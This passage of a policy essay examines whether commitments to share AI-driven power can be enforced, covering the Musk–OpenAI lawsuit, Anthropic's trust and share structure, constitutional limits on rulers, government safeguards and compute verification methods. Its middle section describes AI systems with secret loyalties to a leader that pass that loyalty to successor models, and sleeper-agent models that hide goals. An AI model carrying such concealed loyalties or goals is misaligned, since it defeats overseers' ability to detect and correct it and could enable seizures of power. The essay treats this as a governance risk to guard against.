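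After a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The verdict was only advisory, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains. The judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and pledged to appeal, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports.

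Deadlines for suing seriously weaken any promise about the distant future. Musk had three years to sue from when he learned, or should have learned, of the breach. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations ended in 2017 and it created the for-profit business in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said removed the profit caps, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. When a company abandons a promise in small steps, someone who sues at the first step may have little harm to show, but waiting for serious harm may mean missing the deadline. The Windfall Clause would largely avoid this problem, because each year's missed payment would be a new and obvious breach.

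Musk also had a rival AI business. OpenAI argued that he had tried to hire away its employees to build it, though the jury never had to consider this defence. Competitors have the money and the motive to take a leading company to court, but they might settle the case on terms that help them but not the public.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' vote

Anthropic gave outsiders a say over its board while it was still a fairly young company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. A special class of stock gradually gave them the right to elect a majority of its directors.

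*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by outside lawyers who helped design the trust, explains the trust's original rules. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. They can request information, but the company can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential data. The company and groups of long-standing stockholders with large enough holdings can enforce the trust in court, but the paper mentions no such right for the public.

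The same rules allowed the trustees and stockholders to amend the trust together. The trustees and directors could also amend it together until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe for stockholders, and note that the required supermajority grows over time. The critique *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the trustees could do anything that stockholders disliked.

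In October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the votes as follows:

| Holder | Voting rights |
|---|---|
| The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| The seven co-founders, through a single share | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining directors |
| Holders of ordinary shares, including the public | The other 49.9% |
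| Employees other than the co-founders | A vote on certain limited matters |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None on their special shares, unless the law requires it |

The founders can keep a majority of the votes even if they give away most of their shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake, which would leave them with about 2% of Anthropic and 50.1% of the vote. If a majority of them can't agree on how to use the special share, its votes split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares. The special share disappears once the entity that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's power to elect directors has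 no end date.

But Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders may be able to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and the trust to take over only once enough of them have left. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that the employees' stock would break ties on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right, the employees could hold the deciding vote in a dispute between the trustees and the founders. Events at OpenAI in 2023 suggest that employees may back the leaders they work for.

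The trustees can nevertheless replace most of the board without going to court, which is a strong right. No public dispute has yet shown whether they would use it against the founders. Anthropic has also put about 5% of its stock into its own Public Benefit Fund. Like the share-based version of the Windfall Clause, this sets aside an asset that already exists, though the fund belongs to Anthropic and the shares generally carry no votes.

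### Which promises had someone to enforce them?

| Promise | Who outside the company can enforce it? | Could they detect a breach? | Would they want to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause (proposed) | The distributor | Yes, if the company reports its profits honestly | Yes, if the distributor is independent |
| Nonprofit control of OpenAI | Attorneys general | Formal changes, but not informal influence | Yes, but they also have other interests |
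| OpenAI's capped returns | Attorneys general, before the caps ended | Yes | They accepted the change |
| OpenAI's help for a rival | Nobody | Only in part | A rival would, but has no right to |
| OpenAI's AGI terms with Microsoft | Microsoft | In part, through its access to OpenAI's technology | Yes, to protect its own interests |
| Anthropic's trust | Large, long-standing stockholders | In part | Only if they think the trust serves them |

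Microsoft came closest to having the right, the information and the motive to enforce a promise, but it used its position to secure its own access to OpenAI's technology. The attorneys general also had real power, but they used it in a negotiation in which OpenAI dropped its profit caps. Nobody had a right to enforce OpenAI's charter pledge, the promise most relevant to sharing power between rivals.

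A stronger pledge would be a contract with a named rival that gave it the kind of protection Microsoft had. The contract would define in measurable terms what triggers it, let the rival or an independent panel inspect the evidence, and transfer shares or computing capacity before either company had won. The rival would still need a government willing and able to enforce a judgment against the winner.

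## Can a government bind the people who will command its AI?

A contract between AI companies is worth little unless a government will enforce it, and no higher authority makes a government keep its promises to its own citizens. A court can rule that a president has broken the law, but it has no soldiers to enforce the ruling. Yet many constitutions have restrained powerful people for generations. The best-known explanations for this all assume that a ruler needs other people.

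### Why rulers accept limits

*Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, examines how the English crown became a trustworthy borrower. The Stuart kings of the seventeenth century forced wealthy subjects to lend to them, often repaid them late, and dismissed judges who obstructed them. After the revolution of 1688, the crown accepted that only Parliament could grant it taxes, and Parliament later took away its power to dismiss judges at will. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, because lenders now expected to be repaid. The interest rate on long-term government loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in 1739.

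The crown kept the bargain because its opponents had overthrown two kings in 40 years and because it couldn't pay for its wars without Parliament. David Stasavage later found that the government could borrow more cheaply when the Whigs controlled Parliament than when the Tories did. Many of the government's creditors were Whigs, so Parliament's veto protected lenders best when their allies controlled Parliament.

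A legislature with a veto still needs people who will act if the ruler ignores the veto. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (Weingast 1997) imagines a ruler who can survive with the support of either of two groups of citizens but will fall if both resist. The ruler can therefore rob one group as long as the other stays out. Suppose a group loses 3 units each year it is robbed, and each group loses 1 unit by resisting. If the ruler robs group A, group B gains nothing this year by helping. But if B stays out, A won't help when the ruler robs B. If B values each year's units at 90% of the previous year's, losing 3 units every year from next year is as bad as losing 27 now, so B should give up 1 unit to help A.

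The two groups also have to agree on what counts as a breach. In Weingast's account, a written constitution helps by publicly stating the limits on the ruler's power, so each group can expect the other to resist when the ruler exceeds them.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that European elites gave poorer people the vote to prevent revolution. An elite could promise to share its wealth, but it could break that promise once the threat had passed. The vote gave poorer people a say over taxes that lasted beyond the threat. In their model, an elite that faces a constant threat may not need to extend the vote, because everyone can see that it will have to keep sharing its wealth. The vote is most valuable to people who have power now but may soon lose it, such as citizens whose government might automate its army and civil service.

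Parliament could withhold money, Weingast's citizens could withdraw their support, and Europe's poor could revolt. AI that replaced soldiers, officials and workers would weaken all three threats. In the example with two groups, if B still lost only 1 unit by resisting, it would gain from helping A only if their joint resistance had more than about a 3.7% chance of success. People who risked prison or death would need a much higher chance.

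### Loyal machines and exclusive access

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the risk that someone will use AI to seize power once it surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, cyberattack and political strategy. They think leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to do so.

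One danger is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. In one of the report's scenarios, a government under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first if the two conflict. The robots could then obey the leader over the law because of haste and an ambiguous instruction, without anyone having planned a coup.

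AI could also have a hidden loyalty. A chief executive who had replaced most of the staff with obedient AI could have it build the next generation to secretly serve the executive, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors. The armed forces might buy such a system after it passed their tests. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", AI models that conceal a goal until they get a chance to act on it, though only as demonstrations.

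The report also warns that a few people with exclusive access to the most capable systems could get far more planning, research and technical help than anyone trying to stop them. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a developer might be able to run one to ten billion AI workers, if AI by then uses computation as efficiently as the human brain does. Plotters would not need to control the whole army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters kept other units from intervening.

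The report predicts pressure to make government AI systems follow the law, especially in the armed forces, and does not assume that AI will be blindly loyal by default. But it also predicts that leaders will want obedient systems for ordinary reasons, such as getting their policies carried out, long before any of them thinks of seizing power.

### Who could remove the safeguards?

Forethought recommends rules on how people may use AI, audits, the use of several suppliers, access for several independent bodies, and limits on how much military AI one person can direct. A leader might repeal, waive or ignore any of these.

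A company can set rules on use in its contracts with the government and in its model specification, a written statement of how its AI should behave. But the company can rewrite its specification, and the government can choose a supplier with looser terms. In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

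How long a government rule lasts depends on its legal form. A president can revoke an executive order alone, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office in 2025. An act of Congress is harder to undo because a president can't repeal it alone, but the president could still tell officials to interpret it narrowly. AI that refused unlawful orders would make a rule harder to ignore, but only if nobody could retrain it.

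An audit's usefulness depends on who appoints the auditor and who must listen to the findings. A company can replace an auditor it pays, and a government can classify the results. Legal protection for auditors may not help in time. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Forethought adds that an auditor could easily miss a secret loyalty if the developer's technology was far ahead of the auditor's. A clean audit of one model would also provide little evidence about the next.

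Shared access would let Congress, the courts and independent researchers use systems as capable as the president's. The owner of the systems could end this access by citing security, or keep a stronger model secret. American policy has so far done more to secure access for the government than to share it. In August 2026, the White House met leading AI companies to discuss a voluntary framework for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House kept the terms confidential. In September, a group of policy advocates wrote to Trump asking him to publish the terms. Their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objects to a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access to frontier AI.

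Buying from several suppliers helps only if it takes more than one of them to stage a coup. Suppose four suppliers each provide a quarter of an army's AI, and each independently has a 5% chance of having a hidden loyalty. The chance that at least one is compromised is 18.5%, compared with 5% for a single supplier, but the chance that at least two are compromised is only 1.4%. Four suppliers are therefore safer than one if the other three-quarters of the army could stop a rebellious quarter, but more dangerous if they couldn't. The suppliers' systems might also share a flaw, for example if all four built on the same model. The Pentagon awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025, but it could drop any of them.

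Requiring several people to approve an order works against a rogue officer, but less well against the person who appoints the others. In the United States, for example, two officers must act together to carry out a nuclear launch, but the president alone has the authority to order one. Requiring several approvals would restrain a president only if at least one approver were someone the president couldn't dismiss, such as a leader of the opposition in Congress. Presidents would probably object that this interferes with their constitutional role as commander-in-chief, and the courts might agree.

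Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that a leader acting alone couldn't remove others, such as government oversight and contract terms that a supplier enforces technically. A supplier can enforce its terms while the AI runs on the supplier's computers, but this would be much harder once the government had its own copy. Forethought also argues that leaders may never consider seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity, so safeguards could help by preventing one. This seems right for a leader who drifts towards a coup, but a determined plotter would look for the weakest safeguard.

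Even a safeguard that a leader can remove may be useful as an alarm. Suppose the law required the president to publicly announce any order that put military AI under one person's command. Announcing such an order would alert opponents while they might still be able to act. Keeping it secret would break a clear rule, which could help people agree to resist if they found out.

### War powers and secret programmes

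The United States already has laws that require presidents to consult or inform Congress about the use of force. Patell and Guest discuss how to strengthen these laws to reassure foreign rivals. The same changes would also make it harder for a president to use AI weapons without other Americans knowing.

| Area | Present rule | Main exceptions | Changes that Patell and Guest discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
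| Use of force | The president must report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days unless Congress approves | Presidents argue that limited strikes are not "hostilities" or war | Require the president to consult Congress first, or give Congress a larger part in the decision |
| Covert action | The president must inform the intelligence committees before an operation starts | The president may inform only eight members of Congress, or nobody until later | Set a deadline for late reports, limit extensions of secrecy and inform more committees |
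| Special access programmes (the Pentagon's most secret projects) | The Pentagon must report on them to Congress | The defence secretary may withhold details and brief only a few people | Ban such waivers for weapons derived from AI |

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires a president to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress authorizes them. In 2011, the Obama administration argued that the limit did not apply to its air strikes in Libya because they did not amount to hostilities. In 2018, the Trump administration argued that strikes on Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. Both houses of Congress voted in 2019 to end American involvement in the war in Yemen, and in 2020 to limit military action against Iran. Trump vetoed both. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a president needs the support of only 34 senators to keep one in place.

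New laws could also fail to cover AI weapons. Patell and Guest point to the War Powers Consultation Act, a 2014 bill that would have covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by autonomous systems might involve no soldiers and end within hours. Congress never passed that bill or two later ones that Patell and Guest describe. They expect that a bill creating a narrow duty to consult Congress would be more likely to pass than one giving Congress a larger role in starting wars.

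The rules on covert action have even wider gaps. If the president doesn't report an operation beforehand, the law requires a report only "in a timely fashion", and Congress and the White House have disagreed about what that means. The president can also restrict a report to eight members of Congress, the party leaders in each house and the heads of the intelligence committees, and can renew the restriction after 180 days by stating that extraordinary circumstances persist. Patell and Guest warn that these exceptions could keep the rest of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

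Telling a few members of Congress may not restrain a president much either, because they can't easily warn anyone else. In 2003, after a briefing on a secret surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney to complain that he couldn't evaluate the programme because he wasn't allowed to consult his staff. The public learned of the programme more than two years later, from a newspaper. In Weingast's terms, Rockefeller had seen a possible breach but could not coordinate with others against it.

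The Pentagon could ban waivers for AI weapons in its own policy, but a later defence secretary could lift the ban. Congress could instead write the ban into law. The annual defence bill for 2026 provided for a Pentagon committee to propose guardrails against the misuse of advanced AI, but the department would again be writing its own limits. Patell and Guest note that a sudden effort to regulate AI weapons, by any of these routes, could convince rivals that the United States is close to having them.

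Congress also controls military spending, as Parliament did in England. The US Constitution forbids it to fund an army for more than two years at a time, so a president has to keep asking for money. Human soldiers need to be paid every month, but a robot the army already owns can keep working after Congress cuts off the money. It would still need power, spare parts and ammunition, so Congress would not lose its leverage at once, though a president with large stocks of these could hold out for longer.

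### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his administration's new name for AI. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, though the White House now lists Musk's company as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that the companies agreed to set up:

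- controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The comparison with a constitution is weak because a constitution limits the government, while published accounts of the accord describe duties only for the companies.

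The signatories set their first deadlines on 3 December. According to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, each company has until 31 December to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore hire an auditor by the December deadline and still have no audit for a long time.

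The accord could still produce useful evidence. An auditor who checks whether a model behaves as intended might discover a hidden loyalty, and a board committee could hear about it even if the chief executive wanted to conceal it. Whether that happens depends on the committee's independence. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors. The auditors would also check the company's controls, not what an official asked the AI to do.

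The government's part is mainly to supervise the companies. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted a charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on AI risks, including "model control and accountability". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force is planning a system for companies to warn the government early about security breaches and other incidents, and that it did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

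Under these plans, the government would learn more about the companies, but Congress and the public would not learn more about the government. The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, and one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, is a defence undersecretary. Both work for the president and belong to parts of the government that could use AI in secret. They can pressure a company that hides an incident, but they are badly placed to stop a president from misusing AI.

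The government's own use of AI remains subject to the US Constitution, the war powers and covert action laws, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon can change. The published accounts of the accord describe no additional limits.

### Limits that start with the next president

The accord mentions that governments might eventually turn its measures into law. If Congress does, it could also limit how the president uses AI. Forethought extends the veil-of-ignorance argument to such limits, but the argument is weaker for a sitting president because people already know whom the limits would bind.

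Congress could deal with this by making the limits start later. When it proposed a two-term limit for presidents in 1947, it exempted Harry Truman, who was then in office. A law taking effect on 20 January 2029 would likewise bind a president nobody can yet name, so either party might want its protection.

The next president might persuade a friendly Congress to repeal an ordinary law. A constitutional amendment would be safer, because repealing it would require approval from two-thirds of both houses and 38 of the 50 states, so any 13 states could block repeal. But passing it would be just as hard, and the states last ratified an amendment in 1992.

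If AI can replace human researchers in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues forecast, waiting until 2029 would also leave the current president free of the new limits during what could be the most important years. Congress could delay only the limits on command and start the rules on notice and record-keeping at once, since those take less away from the president.

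## Could the parties see a breach in time?

The United States and the Soviet Union had time to argue about one radar for six years. Two AI powers might have only months to discover a breach and respond, and they would have many more kinds of activity to watch.

### What inspectors would have to observe

Suppose the United States and China agree to split future resources equally and to develop AI at about the same pace until then. Each would want to know how many AI chips the other has, because chips limit how much AI anyone can train or run. But a chip count would not show how the chips are used. The same chips can train an ordinary product or a system that speeds up weapons research, and they can run a million copies of a finished model to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. A better training method also gets more out of each chip, and weapons and income from AI can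 shift the balance of power even if every chip stays where it should be.

Existing proposals cover these things unevenly:

| What the parties would have to observe | What existing proposals offer |
|---|---|
| AI chips | Registers, factory monitoring, inspections and searches for hidden sites |
| Training runs | Limits on computation, declared training records and partial reruns |
| Use of finished models | Confidential checks of inputs and outputs, for large-scale use |
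| Research advances | Interviews, whistleblowers and monitoring of high-risk organisations |
| Weapons and wealth | Limits on models specialised for military use, but little else |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers any rule that can be stated in terms of AI models, data and code, as long as breaking it takes thousands of chips for several months. One such rule would require a developer to share access to its best model. Inspectors would have to confirm that the answers foreign users get come from the promised model, and that the developer has no better one. The second check is harder because it requires a complete list of the developer's models.

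*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, monitor those above 10^22, and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ways to check such research restrictions, covering covert projects, declared laboratories, declared chips and the general spread of dangerous knowledge. A person can carry a new algorithm in their head, so the draft treaty relies heavily on interviews and whistleblowers to detect banned research.

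Weapons and wealth get the least attention. Baker and colleagues include limits on military models, but warn that small AI systems, which their methods would miss, may be enough for narrow military tasks. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the methods in eight proposals into categories, none of which covers AI-designed weapons or income earned by AI. These proposals mostly aim to make AI safer or slow it down, so they did not need ways to track either. A treaty that divided future resources would also need conventional arms inspectors and financial auditors.

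### Declared chips, new chips and hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that a control regime must cover any group of chips large enough to break the agreement. The regime must therefore keep monitored chips within the rules, track new chips, and find hidden ones.

For the first task, Koopmanschap and Barten would put every AI chip in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have physical access, cameras would watch the machines, and sensors would measure their power use and network traffic. If doubts remained, the operator could cut the power to the whole building from one point. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be enough. A government could still expel the inspectors from its territory, but the other side would know at once that something was wrong.

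The second task is manageable because few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre, and the parties could stop production at any factory that refused inspection. A US–Chinese agreement would also have to cover the Chinese factories that make chips for Huawei. The task would become harder if smaller, simpler factories could one day make chips good enough to use in a violation.

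Finding hidden chips is the weak point. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China without naming a company, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. The facilities Epoch AI has located hold only about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities.

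Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (an H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip). Smaller ones are much harder to detect because their cooling equipment starts to look ordinary.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | What is visible from outside | Known data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
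| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Electricity records have the same limitation. A 100-kilowatt load looks like that of a mid-sized business, and there are millions of those.

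These figures assume that no state is trying to hide its sites. If one is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Even a site of 100,000 would need less than a tenth of the chips that Epoch AI attributes to China without naming an owner. Two of the eight proposals include no method for finding hidden sites.

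Koopmanschap and Barten admit that the 10,000-chip limit rests on a single public study. The study's software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Their analysis leaves out consumer chips, legal and commercial obstacles, and what happens after someone detects a violation. Its most serious omission, for a treaty between rivals, is how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home.

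Monitoring only the leading AI developers would not be enough to detect a breach. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that together they probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, though their share may grow.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, which they call layers. Three rely on technology and three on people.

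| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity for confidential checks | Early versions exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange, to compare with declared work | Designs exist, but need development and testing |
| Physical sensors | Instruments measure signals such as power use, to estimate how much work the chips did | Researchers have tested some on single chips |
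| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Could start soon, but with uncertain results |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon, but with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Already possible, but hard for third parties to check |

At each layer, inspectors have to answer four questions. Did the declared work happen as the operator described it? Did that work follow the rules? Did the known data centres do any undeclared work? Are there undeclared data centres? A rational cheat would choose the violation that is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations of the first three kinds but only 40% of hidden data centres, the cheat would build a hidden data centre, and the real detection rate would be 40%.

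One layer of detection can catch what another misses. If three layers each had a 30% chance of missing a hidden site and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. But a state that kept its project small and staffed it with loyal people could weaken the whistleblower programme, the interviews and foreign spying at once.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that most verification methods need years of research, but that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Later, servers around the world could roughly verify a chip's location by measuring how long it takes to answer their signals. This would require more secure chips than those in use today, because someone who extracted a chip's secret key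 could fake its location.

Another proposal is to connect chips in small groups (128 chips, for example), with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Text from a finished model would fit through the slow links, but the much larger flow of data needed to train one model across many groups would not. Engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment.

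*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, also combines methods for all three of Koopmanschap and Barten's tasks. The methods include inspectors, cameras, cryptographic proof of training, factory inspections, satellite searches and a register of chip locations.

Inspections are the most readily available of these tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them "currently deployable" but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a four-level scale for AI audits. Two rival superpowers would need the highest level, which is designed to detect active deception and is not yet feasible.

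### Checking claims without learning secrets

Neither government would let the other's inspectors examine its best models or training methods, because the inspectors could pass what they learned to their own government. The inspection itself would then change the balance of power.

One solution is confidential computing, a security feature that some AI chips already have. The operator supplies its model in encrypted form, and the inspector supplies an encrypted test. Both sides examine the program that will run the test, and the chip gives only that program access to the data. The inspector receives a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", with a digital signature that shows it came from the approved program. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions could withstand a determined state, which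 might tamper with the chip or have influence over its manufacturer.

The parties could instead build a small computing centre that they both guard. The operator would bring in records of its work, the centre would rerun selected parts, and only the verdict would leave. Somebody would still have to check that the operator brings the real records.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for this purpose. It would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and calculate a hash of everything that passed. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes even slightly. The inspector would keep the hashes but never see the data. Later, the inspector would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to take the matching data to the guarded centre for checking. The operator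 could watch the inspector's line through an optical splitter to make sure that only hashes went out.

The inspector could check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If an operator falsified 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Smaller violations would take more checks to catch. If the operator falsified only 0.01%, the same 3,200 checks would have a 27% chance, and the inspector would need about 32,000 to get back to 96%.

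The device exists only as a design, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would not stop secret work inside the data centre, but it would make the results hard to get out. It also depends on guards to make sure there are no other cables, and it can't find an undeclared data centre.

### Tests on real chips in 2026

The best experimental evidence concerns physical sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip trained AI models, ran finished ones or did other work. A classifier told these activities apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not encountered before.

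Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as ordinary use. The classifier still detected three of their four methods at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth, which mixed small updates to the model with ordinary use, only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during each update raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, which could matter a great deal to someone trying to win a race.

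Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that does not need examples of cheating. The inspector records the chip's current during permitted work, then sounds an alarm whenever the current differs from that record. On one H200 chip, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

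That is impressive for one chip, but harder to use in a data centre. If 10,000 chips each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 27,000 a day. They could ignore alarms from only a few chips, since a large training run would set off alarms on many chips at once, but nobody has yet tested this at scale.

The monitor also depends on an original recording that contains only permitted work. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute recording of permitted work hid one kind of disguised training from the monitor. Checking the monitor with ordinary training did not reveal the problem, because it still caught more than 99% of that. An inspector would have to ensure that the operator did nothing forbidden during the recording, or make the recording on another chip and hope that the two chips behaved alike. Kimpson used a very small AI model, and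 the operator in the test did not adapt its disguise to the monitor.

Even a perfect version of these sensors would miss an important kind of breach. They distinguish training from the use of finished models, but an intelligence explosion would depend on finished models that do AI research. A chip running an AI researcher might have the same power draw as one running a customer service assistant. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to examine what the model was doing, under the confidential arrangements that are not yet secure.

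### Can anyone measure a research advance?

The parties would also have to agree on which work counts as AI research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower definition that leaves room for safety work, but would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress. They treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That is reasonable for most research, but a clever idea can need little compute until someone tests it at scale.

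The parties could monitor the results of the research instead of the research itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's figures. But he points out that pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A party could therefore stay within the limit while making its models much more useful for research.

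Companies could also report how they work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and check such figures. Both governments would need similar access to each other's laboratories, including secret ones.

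Testing finished models would provide a further check, but it is getting harder too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

### How quickly could a violation become too small to see?

The compute needed to reach a given level of AI falls as developers find better methods, so a limit that inspectors can enforce today may be unenforceable next year. If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10^26 in a year. A site of that size is about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect.

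*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks onto a single scale, to compare old and new models that had never taken the same test. Using this scale, it estimates that the compute developers need to reach a given level falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10,000 chips one year to reach today would take about 1,700 chips the same time to reach a year from now. The next table compares this with a rate half as fast.

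| Time from now | Chips needed if efficiency improves sixfold a year | Chips needed if it improves threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 year | 1,700 | 3,300 |
| 2 years | 280 | 1,100 |
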